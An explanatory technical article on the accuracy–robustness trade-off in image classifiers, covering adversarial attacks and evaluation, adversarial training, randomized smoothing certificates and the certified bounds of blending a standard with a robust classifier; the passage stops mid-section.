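# Blending a standard classifier with an adversarially robust one: the accuracy–robustness trade-off and its certified bounds

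## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and certificates

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input to cause a mistake. The subject grew out of image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that a change too faint for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture with high confidence. A network trained only for accuracy on unaltered images usually has almost no defence against such changes. Special training adds resistance, but the resistant network makes more mistakes on unaltered images. One response is to average the outputs of a standard network and a resistant one, with a single weight that sets how much each counts.

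### What the attacker may change

A classifier receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue levels). CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark in this field, consists of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of the same length as the image x. Adding δ to a correctly classified image makes the classifier mislabel it, and the size of δ stays within an attack budget ε that the evaluator fixes in advance.

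Two measures of a perturbation's size are standard. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Image files store each colour level as a whole number from 0 to 255, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the network, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every level by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. An attacker can use it all to change one number by half its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 numbers in the image, which changes each by about 2.3 steps. Changing every number by the 8 steps allowed under the ℓ∞ budget gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Accuracy figures under different budgets are therefore not comparable.

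Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change the budget allows to each image. An image the model misclassifies without any attack counts as an error in both, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

A classifier's raw outputs are scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logit zᵢ of class i into a probability by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest, so a model that gives 0.70 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog" has a margin of 0.50. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin to describe an attack as a search for the perturbation within the budget that makes the lead of the originally predicted class as small as possible.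 If the smallest lead is still positive, no permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Nobody can try every perturbation, so evaluators search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack of the field. Let L be the model's loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true class y. From a random starting point inside the budget, the attacker repeats

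xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each number in the image to raise the loss. The attacker moves every number by a small step s in that direction, and the projection Π then moves any number outside the permitted range back to the nearest limit. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues took steps of 2/255. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

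Accuracy under attack depends a good deal on the number of steps the attack takes. One network trained for robustness scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

PGD also has weak points, which Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to cover in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls and restart from the best point so far. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability), and the other maximises a loss built from differences between logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.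 It tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The variety guards against gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although harmful perturbations exist. The simplest cause is the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by a large constant does not change the predicted classes, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Their cross-entropy attack reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make plain PGD's estimate of robust accuracy much more accurate. In the most extreme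 case in their survey, a model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the logit-difference attack.

Robust accuracy measures performance under the worst permitted perturbation, so any perturbation that causes a misclassification counts, whatever method found it. An attack that fails to find one doesn't prove that none exists, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The best estimate counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack tried, because different attacks succeed on different images. For example, one defence in the survey kept 20.44% robust accuracy against the strongest single attack and 18.50% against all four together. Across 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the original paper in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

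RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, also accepts lower figures from adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles from a larger pool of attacks, and these matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences held out for testing. They also found that changing ε changes how models rank, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞ all ten models moved by at least two places. PGD alone overstates a model's robustness, even with many steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 comparison of ImageNet models, reports accuracy under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, and for eleven models the AutoAttack figure is 2.3 to 6.0 points lower.

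### Training for robustness

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The trainer handles the outer minimization by updating the parameters on the perturbed images as if they were the training data. This takes a lot of computation, since each update needs a fresh attack, and it requires a larger network. Small networks trained this way ended up predicting one class for every image. The wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy under adversarial training and 95.2% when trained on unaltered images, a difference of about eight points.

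TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes that cost adjustable. They split the robust error (the share of inputs an attacker can get misclassified) into two parts: the natural error, which is the share already wrong without an attack, and the boundary error, which is the share classified correctly but lying within ε of the decision boundary. For two classes, with labels y = ±1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the prediction, the training loss has one term for each:

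φ( f(x)·y ) + maximum over x′ within ε of x of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ).

Here φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards agreement between the scores at x and at the attacked input x′. It does not use the true label, so it penalises disagreement even when the prediction at x is wrong. A larger λ favours accuracy over robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the form for more than two classes, in which the second term becomes β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities at x′ and at x. This divergence is zero when the probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Unlike a larger λ, a larger β favours robustness.

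The parameter acts only during training. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing the balance therefore means training a new model. Comparing ten settings means training ten networks, each with an attack inside every update. In a blend of two finished models, the weight can be changed at any time without retraining.

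### What a certificate adds

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, trace the demand for guarantees to models that looked robust until a stronger attack broke them. A certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than some radius changes the prediction at a given input. The share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound on its robust accuracy, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. These bounds can be close. For one model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a verifier had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points.

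The most basic certificate comes from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change. Suppose that every class probability pᵢ has Lipschitz constant L (no longer the loss) in the norm of the attack budget, so that

|pᵢ(x + δ) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ L·‖δ‖.

At x, the top class a leads every other class b by at least the margin m. A perturbation can lower pₐ by at most L‖δ‖ and raise p_b by at most the same amount, so the lead after the attack is at least m − 2L‖δ‖. That is positive, and the prediction stands, whenever

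‖δ‖ < m / (2L).

A model with a margin of 0.6 and a Lipschitz constant of 1 thus has a certified radius of 0.3. The radius grows with the margin and shrinks as the Lipschitz constant increases. A usable bound on that constant is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound, but in a deep network the product can be so large that the certified radius is almost zero.

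Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by changing the classifier. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the usual definition. Take any base classifier f, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the input, and let the smoothed classifier return the class that f chooses most often. If f picks the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

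R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Practitioners usually replace p_B by its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 the radius is about 0.64; with p_A = 0.99 it is about 1.16. Nothing in the theorem depends on the architecture of f.

The certifier cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it classifies between 10,000 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image and uses a statistical lower bound on p_A. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not with certainty. A base classifier trained without noisy images gives unstable predictions on them, which leads to small radii, but training on noise can lower clean accuracy. The radius is also measured in the ℓ2 norm, so on a CIFAR image it would have to reach 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget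 of 8/255.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Every method so far loses clean accuracy in gaining robustness, which leaves open whether a better method could avoid the loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no method can. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95. Each of the other d features is the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and is almost useless alone. But averaging these weak features cancels most of the noise. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can reverse the sign of each weak feature's mean, which makes the average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, whose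 value is ±1.

They prove that any classifier for this problem that misclassifies a share e of clean inputs has robust accuracy of at most e·p/(1 − p). At p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy. More data does not help, because the trade-off comes from the distribution itself.

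Zhang and colleagues gave a starker example, in which stripes of width ε with alternating labels divide the interval from 0 to 1. The perfect classifier has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, since every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50%.

Both proofs depend on a distribution whose classes are close enough for an attacker's perturbations to make them overlap. The main reply is that real benchmarks don't have this property. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that images of different classes in the standard datasets lie more than twice the usual budget ε apart. If so, balls of radius ε around images of different classes don't overlap, so a classifier can give each ball its image's label and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those images. Bai and colleagues accept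 this conclusion in their adaptive smoothing paper, and add that existing methods still fall far short of what is possible.

The reply seems right, but it shows only that such a classifier exists, not how to find one from a finite training set or make it generalize to new images. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that, even where a perfect robust classifier exists, a network may get its accuracy from brittle features and lose accuracy when training removes them. Their experiments fit that reading. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small training sets, particularly from MNIST, but reduced it on full datasets. On the standard benchmarks, then, the trade-off persists under present training methods, but no theorem shows that it is unavoidable there.

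### The gap on current benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the trade-off by comparing all 186 robust models on RobustBench with the best published standard models. The table shows the most robust model on each of the three main ℓ∞ tracks, with accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark and ℓ∞ budget | Best standard model, clean | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, AutoAttack | Clean gap (points) |
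|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 5.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 20.95 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 12.20 |

Robustness accounts for only part of this gap, because the best standard models also use different architectures. Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard one of the same design. Among exact matches, the robust models' clean accuracy is lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include old and weak defences. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may understate what robust training can now do.

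MixedNUTS, which blends a standard and a robust classifier, comes closest of the ℓ∞ entries on CIFAR-10 to the clean accuracy of the best standard model, falling 4.27 points short.

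## How the two models are blended and what the mixing weight does

MixedNUTS, like the earlier blends from the same group, averages two sets of class probabilities. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that the standard model gives class i on input x, and qᵢ(x) the probability that the robust model gives it. The blend's score for class i is

log( (1 − α)·pᵢ(x) + α·qᵢ(x) ),

where the mixing weight α is the robust model's share, from 0 to 1. The blend predicts the class with the highest score. At α = 0 it is simply the standard model, and at α = 1 the robust one. Both models receive the same input, and they need not share an architecture or a training method, only a list of classes. In the MixedNUTS paper, Bai and colleagues contrast this with ordinary ensembles, which combine several models built for the same goal. A blend has two models with different roles, so the number stays at two and each prediction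 costs one run of each.

The logarithm never changes the prediction, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm. It is included because most attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to them. Softmax of these logarithms gives back exactly the blended probabilities, which already sum to 1. Without the logarithm, the software would apply softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. In a ten-class problem, a blend that gives one class a probability of 1 would then appear to give it only e/(e + 9), or about 23%. Bai and colleagues warn in the adaptive smoothing paper that this redundant softmax can cause gradient masking. The logarithm also lets the blend replace an ordinary classifier in existing code. Anyone who needs only the probabilities can leave it out, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*.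 They blend two mixture-of-experts models, networks in which a router sends each input to one or a few of several sub-networks.

### A three-class example

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and an attacker has made the standard model completely confident in the second. The robust model still picks the first, but with less confidence.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
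| Standard model under attack | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Robust model under attack | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Blend at α = 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Blend at α = 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |

The standard model's output in this example is the most damaging possible, because it puts all its probability on the robust model's second choice. At α = 0.6, the true class gets 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the second class gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.52, so the blend is wrong. At α = 0.7, the true class gets 0.49 and the second class gets 0.44, so the blend is correct. The prediction changes at α = 2/3, where the robust model's margin of 0.50 equals the margin threshold (1 − α)/α.

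On an unaltered image, the robust model might be narrowly wrong, with probabilities (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), while the standard model gives (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). At α = 0.7 the blend's probabilities are about (0.57, 0.36, 0.08), so the standard model corrects the mistake with only 30% of the weight. Any α between about 0.67 and 0.90 gives the right answer on both images. That range exists because the robust model has a margin of 0.50 where it is right and only 0.10 where it is wrong. If its probabilities on the unaltered image had been (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), the blend at α = 0.7 would have made the same mistake.

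When α is below 1/2, the blend has no protection against an attacker who fully controls the standard model. The attacker can give a wrong class a blended probability of at least 1 − α, while the true class can never get more than α, however certain the robust model is. The MixedNUTS formula therefore restricts α to between 1/2 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues set it to at least 0.5 in their dual model. Consistent with this, when Bai and colleagues blended two small networks and attacked the blend itself, its accuracy under attack was near zero until α reached about 0.5, then climbed quickly. As α grows, clean accuracy falls from the standard model's level towards the robust model's.

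### Locally biased smoothing

The formula came from an attempt to fix randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over Gaussian noise in the input. In *Certified Robustness via Locally Biased Randomized Smoothing*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2022) objected that the usual method adds the same zero-mean noise everywhere. Such noise tends to flatten the classifier's scores. If the original function has Lipschitz constant L, the smoothed function also changes no faster than L. The noise also cannot improve a linear classifier, because averaging a·(x + ε) + b over noise ε with mean zero gives back a·x + b. They argued that flatness is a poor substitute for robustness, because by that standard the ideal classifier would give every input the same answer.

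Their alternative was to let the noise have a nonzero mean, chosen separately for each input. Take a two-class problem in which the sign of g(x) = a·x + b gives the class. Noise with mean m changes the average score by a·m. If the true class is +1, the best m is the one that raises the score most. When the size of m may not exceed a limit γ, the largest possible rise is γ‖a‖\*. The star marks the dual norm, which is the ordinary ℓ2 norm if the limit is in ℓ2, and the sum of absolute values if the limit is in ℓ∞. If the true class is −1, the best choice lowers the score by the same amount. For a neural network, they treated g as linear near x and put its gradient in place of a. The smoothed score is then

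g(x) + γ·h(x)·‖∇g(x)‖\*,

where h(x) is +1 or −1 and stands for the true class. Only the mean of the noise enters the formula, so the classifier needs no random sampling. (Anderson and Sojoudi write α for the limit; γ is the later notation and keeps it apart from the mixing weight.) As an example, suppose g(x) = −0.2, the gradient norm is 2 and h(x) = +1. With γ = 0.05 the score rises to −0.1 and the prediction stays at −1. With γ = 0.15 it rises to +0.1 and the prediction flips.

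The true class of a new input is unknown, so h has to be a guess, called the direction oracle. The guess used was the label of the nearest stored training example. The oracle decides which way to push the decision boundary, and a classifier with mediocre accuracy may still do that well. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the rule approximates the score that g would give after a single gradient step of size γ towards the oracle's class. A one-step attack moves the image away from its true class, so the method is described as a pre-emptive "anti-attack".

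The push helps some inputs and harms others. For a linear classifier, it moves an input exactly γ further from the decision boundary if the oracle agrees with the original prediction. If they disagree, the input may move closer to the boundary or change class. The certified radius also has an upper bound that depends on the input's distance from stored examples with the other label, because a perturbation that changes the nearest neighbour could change the direction of the push. Anderson and Sojoudi accepted these losses, arguing that no method can make every input more robust at once.

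As γ grows, the second term dominates and the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour oracle. Gaussian smoothing instead produces a constant classifier as its noise grows. Anderson and Sojoudi saw both methods as interpolating between a base classifier chosen for accuracy and a limiting classifier that should be robust, and they thought the nearest-neighbour oracle was a much better limit than a constant classifier.

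They tested this on MNIST by separating images of the digit eight from all others, with a small convolutional network as the base and a nearest-neighbour oracle that stored only ten examples. As the noise increased, the accuracy of Gaussian smoothing fell to 50%, which is chance on this balanced test, while biased smoothing settled at the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy. The robustness results are weaker evidence because PGD computed its perturbations from the base network's gradients, which is an easier test than attacking the complete smoothed classifier. They acknowledged that this may partly explain the nearest-neighbour classifier's resistance.

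### From two classes to many

Bai and colleagues first extended the rule by applying it to each class separately, which gives class i the score gᵢ(x) + γ·hᵢ(x)·‖∇gᵢ(x)‖\*. The flaw is that a class can score highest merely because its gradient is large. Suppose γ = 1. A class with gᵢ = 0.7, hᵢ = 0.6 and a gradient norm of 1 scores 1.3. A class that both models score low, with gᵢ = 0.1 and hᵢ = 0.2, gets 2.1 if its gradient norm is 10. Dividing each score by 1 + γ‖∇gᵢ(x)‖\* fixes this, giving the first class 0.65 and the second about 0.19. The division also turns the score into a weighted average of gᵢ and hᵢ, equal to gᵢ at γ = 0 and approaching hᵢ as γ grows.

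That limit made the oracle the bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour classifiers correctly classify only about 35% of unaltered images, whereas an adversarially trained network can reach 50% under attack. Bai and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a robust neural network, which can come from adversarial training, TRADES or randomized smoothing. This change also removes the need to keep training images in memory at test time.

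### Four trust terms, and logits against probabilities

In the two-class rule, the oracle gives only a direction, +1 or −1, and the gradient norm determines how far to push. A robust network has graded outputs of its own, so the reason for the gradient norm no longer applies. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a general trust term Rᵢ(x), which sets how much the robust model counts at a given input:

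( gᵢ(x) + γ·Rᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x) ) / ( 1 + γ·Rᵢ(x) ).

They compared four candidates.

| Trust term Rᵢ(x) | Reason for trying it |
|---|---|
| The constant 1 | The simplest choice |
| Gradient norm of the standard model's score for class i | Carries over the two-class rule directly |
| Gradient norm of the standard model's highest score | Needs one gradient instead of one per class |
| Standard model's gradient norm for class i divided by the robust model's | Takes the vulnerability of both models into account |

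The idea behind the three gradient-based terms is that an attacker can easily change a steep score. If the standard model's score is steep at x, the robust model should get more weight.

The comparison also covered whether g and h should be the models' logits or their probabilities. For each option, Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy under PGD against clean accuracy. The main test on CIFAR-10 used two small image networks (ResNet-18s), one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The attack took ten steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A second test kept the same budget but used twenty steps, and paired a standard ConvNeXt-T, a newer architecture, with a wide network trained by TRADES. A third used ResNet-18s and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The constant trust term with probabilities gave the best curve in all three tests.

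PGD was the only attack used, so the exact height of these curves is somewhat uncertain. The ranking of the trust terms is probably more reliable. Gradient-based terms put a gradient calculation inside the classifier, which makes gradient masking more likely. They still ranked lower, even though any masking would have made them look better than they are.

The constant probably performed better because a gradient describes the model at one point, while robustness depends on the whole ball of permitted perturbations around it. This makes no difference for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere. But a neural network can be almost flat at x and very steep a short distance away, within the attacker's budget. The trust term then gives the standard model too much weight, and an attacker can look for perturbed images where this happens. Softmax makes such images easy to find.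 When an attack drives the standard model's probability for a wrong class close to 1, small further changes to the image barely change that probability, so its gradient is close to zero. A trust term proportional to that gradient would remove nearly all the robust model's influence just when the blend needs it. The constant also takes less computation than the class-by-class gradient term, which needs a separate gradient for every class and is impractical on a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet.

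A simpler advantage of probabilities is that they are bounded. Whatever the attacker does, the standard model can add at most 1 − α to any class's blended probability, whereas its logits have no such limit. In the three-class example, robust logits of (2.00, 0.75, 0.05) correspond to the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Suppose the attacked standard model has logits (0, 20, 0). Averaging the logits at α = 0.7 gives the true class 1.40 and the second class about 6.5, so the blend picks the wrong class. Correcting this requires α above 0.94, or above 0.97 if the attacker raises the standard model's logit from 20 to 40. With probabilities, any α above 2/3 is enough in both cases.

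Setting the trust term to 1 reduces the formula to (gᵢ + γhᵢ)/(1 + γ). The robust model's share is then γ/(1 + γ), which is written as α in the current form of the blend. For example, γ = 1 corresponds to α = 0.5, γ = 2 to about 0.67 and γ = 9 to 0.9. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) presents this fixed-weight version on its own.

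The blend keeps little of locally biased smoothing beyond the idea of a single parameter that moves a classifier from an accurate model to a robust one. It drops the gradient, the biased noise and the nearest-neighbour oracle. Anderson and Sojoudi stressed that their classifier was not a naive linear interpolation between the base model and its oracle, but the blend is a linear interpolation of probabilities. Their argument for the best direction of bias therefore doesn't apply to it, and the blend has to be justified by its own experiments and proofs.

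### The mixing weight and the noise level

The word "smoothing" survived too, and it invites confusion. Bai and colleagues call α the smoothing strength and Zhang and colleagues call it the smoothing parameter, although a blend need not involve any noise. In randomized smoothing, the parameter is the noise level σ, and the average is over one model's outputs on noisy copies of an input. The mixing weight controls an average of two models' outputs on the same input. (Several of these papers also use the letter σ for the softmax function, which has nothing to do with noise.)

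The noise level σ in randomized smoothing also trades accuracy for robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet. Their smoothed classifier's clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1, but more noise allowed larger certified radii. The best certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 49%, with σ = 0.25, and the best at a radius of 3 was 12%, with σ = 1. As σ grows without limit, the smoothed classifier becomes constant, whereas the blend becomes the robust model when α reaches 1. Blending also adds only one run of the standard model per prediction, while randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs.

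A blend can have both a noise level σ and a mixing weight α, because its robust half can itself be a randomized smoothing model. Raising σ then allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, and lowering α recovers the lost accuracy by giving the standard model more weight. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues blended randomized smoothing models with a standard network of 98.50% clean accuracy. They chose α so that the blend's clean accuracy matched that of a stand-alone smoothing model with less noise, which meant that clean accuracy could not explain any difference in certified accuracy between the two.

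## What can be proved about a blend

A blend can be certified even though an attacker may be able to make the standard model give any answer. The standard model can add at most 1 − α to any class's blended probability, so a robust model with a large enough lead still determines the blend's prediction. Bai and colleagues state this as a short lemma, and every certified radius they give for a blend follows from it.

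### The margin lemma

Let y be the class the robust model predicts at an input x, and let α be at least 1/2. Suppose that for every perturbation δ of size at most r, and for every class i other than y,

q_y(x + δ) − qᵢ(x + δ) ≥ (1 − α)/α.

If the robust model predicts y with a margin at or above the margin threshold throughout a ball around x, the blend also predicts y throughout that ball.

The proof compares the blended probabilities of y and i at x + δ. Their difference is

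(1 − α)·(p_y − pᵢ) + α·(q_y − qᵢ).

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so p_y − pᵢ is at least −1 and the first term is at least −(1 − α). By assumption, the second term is at least α·(1 − α)/α, which is 1 − α. The sum is therefore at least zero, so no other class can score higher than y. If the margin is strictly above the threshold, the sum is positive and a tie is impossible too.

The lemma requires the robust model's margin to stay above a threshold that changes sharply with α, but an ordinary certificate guarantees only that the margin stays positive.

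| Mixing weight α | Margin threshold (1 − α)/α | Top-class probability that always suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The last column is 1/(2α). If the robust model gives class y at least this probability, the other classes share at most 1 − 1/(2α), so the margin is at least 1/α − 1, the threshold. With many classes, a lower top probability can also meet the threshold, because the remaining probability may be divided among several of them.

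The lemma is tight in the sense that no lower threshold would work without some assumption about the standard model. For example, the threshold is 0.25 when α = 0.8. If y's lead over class i in the robust model falls to 0.20 somewhere in the ball, and the standard model gives class i a probability of 1 at that point, y's blended lead is 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 = −0.04 and the blend switches to i. For any particular pair of models, though, the lemma is conservative, because a single perturbation has to both reduce the robust model's margin and push the standard model towards the same wrong class. A blend may therefore withstand perturbations much larger than its certified radius.

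Below α = 1/2 the threshold exceeds 1, and no margin can be that large. At exactly 1/2 the robust model would have to assign probability 1 to one class throughout the ball, which a softmax output never does. If the robust model keeps a margin of m throughout the ball around a single input, then by the lemma any α of at least 1/(1 + m) is safe for that input.

The lemma assumes nothing about the standard model, so it holds even against attackers who know both networks and the mixing weight. The proof already allows for the worst output the standard model could give. An attack designed for the blend can therefore change a prediction only if its perturbation brings the robust model's margin below the threshold.

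### A radius from Lipschitz constants

Nobody can check the margin at every point in a ball, so a certificate has to infer it from the robust model's output at x. Suppose that the robust model's probability for class i has Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, in whichever norm measures the attack. As in the ordinary Lipschitz certificate, a perturbation δ can then shrink the lead by at most (L_y + Lᵢ)·‖δ‖, so the lead stays at or above the threshold as long as

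‖δ‖ ≤ ( q_y(x) − qᵢ(x) − (1 − α)/α ) / ( L_y + Lᵢ ).

The certified radius is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all classes i other than y. Bai and colleagues write the same radius with the numerator and denominator multiplied by α. Cancelling α leaves the margin minus the threshold, divided by the sum of the two Lipschitz constants, which shows that blending reduces the radius by subtracting the threshold from the margin. At α = 1 the threshold is zero, and the formula gives the ordinary Lipschitz radius.

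The earlier example, a margin of 0.6 with Lipschitz constants of 1, gave a radius of 0.30. In a blend, the radius falls to 0.24 at α = 0.9, 0.175 at α = 0.8 and 0.09 at α = 0.7, and reaches zero at α = 0.625.

If the constants are the same for all classes, blending reduces every radius by the same absolute amount, so inputs with smaller margins lose a larger share. At α = 0.8, an input with a margin of 0.95 loses about a quarter of its radius, one with a margin of 0.5 loses half, and one with a margin below 0.25 loses its certificate. A blend therefore works better with a robust model that is usually either very sure or wrong than with one that is right by small margins.

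The proof requires only a proved bound on how much the class probabilities can change between x and other points in the ball around it, not a constant that holds over the whole input space. The bound only has to limit how much probability the predicted class can lose and how much the other classes can gain, since changes in the opposite direction do no harm.

### The published radius for a smoothed robust model

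Randomized smoothing is the most practical way to get a robust model with a known Lipschitz constant. For noise of standard deviation σ, Bai and colleagues use the constant √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019). This constant is valid, but half of it is enough for probabilities.

The slope of a smoothed function in any direction equals 1/σ times the average of s·f, where s is the noise along that direction in units of σ and f is the base network's output. Salman and colleagues bounded this by the average of |s|, which is √(2/π). An output that ranged from −1 to 1 could reach that value by taking the sign of s. A probability cannot be negative. The best it can do is to equal 1 where s is positive and 0 where s is negative, and the average is then 1/√(2π), about 0.40. *Your Diffusion Model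 is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) contains this smaller constant, and a second lemma by Salman and colleagues implies it too. Using it doubles every Lipschitz radius of a smoothed model, blended or not, to

σ·√(π/2)·(margin − threshold).

Bai and colleagues also derived a separate radius for smoothed models in the ℓ2 norm. If q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities at x, the blend keeps its answer within

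r = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(α·q₁) − Φ⁻¹(α·q₂ + 1 − α) ).

The derivation assumes the worst possible standard model. It multiplies all of the robust model's class probabilities by α, then adds 1 − α to every class except the top one. The top class still leads exactly when the robust model's margin is above the threshold. The adjusted scores lie between 0 and 1, so the usual smoothing theorem applies to them and gives the formula. When α = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary smoothing radius.

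Under this formula, the radius cannot exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α), however confident the robust model is. The first term is at most Φ⁻¹(α) because q₁ is at most 1, and the second is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − α), which equals −Φ⁻¹(α), because q₂ is at least 0. The limit on the radius is 0.52σ at α = 0.7, 0.84σ at α = 0.8 and 1.28σ at α = 0.9. An unblended smoothed model has no such limit in theory, because its radius grows without bound as q₁ approaches 1.

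### A sharper radius from the same lemma

The ceiling comes from the order of the steps, not from blending itself. After scaling, the top class's score cannot exceed α. The smoothing theorem doesn't use that limit, so its bound must also cover functions that jump between 0 and 1. At α = 0.8, this includes scores above 0.8, which the handicapped classifier cannot produce.

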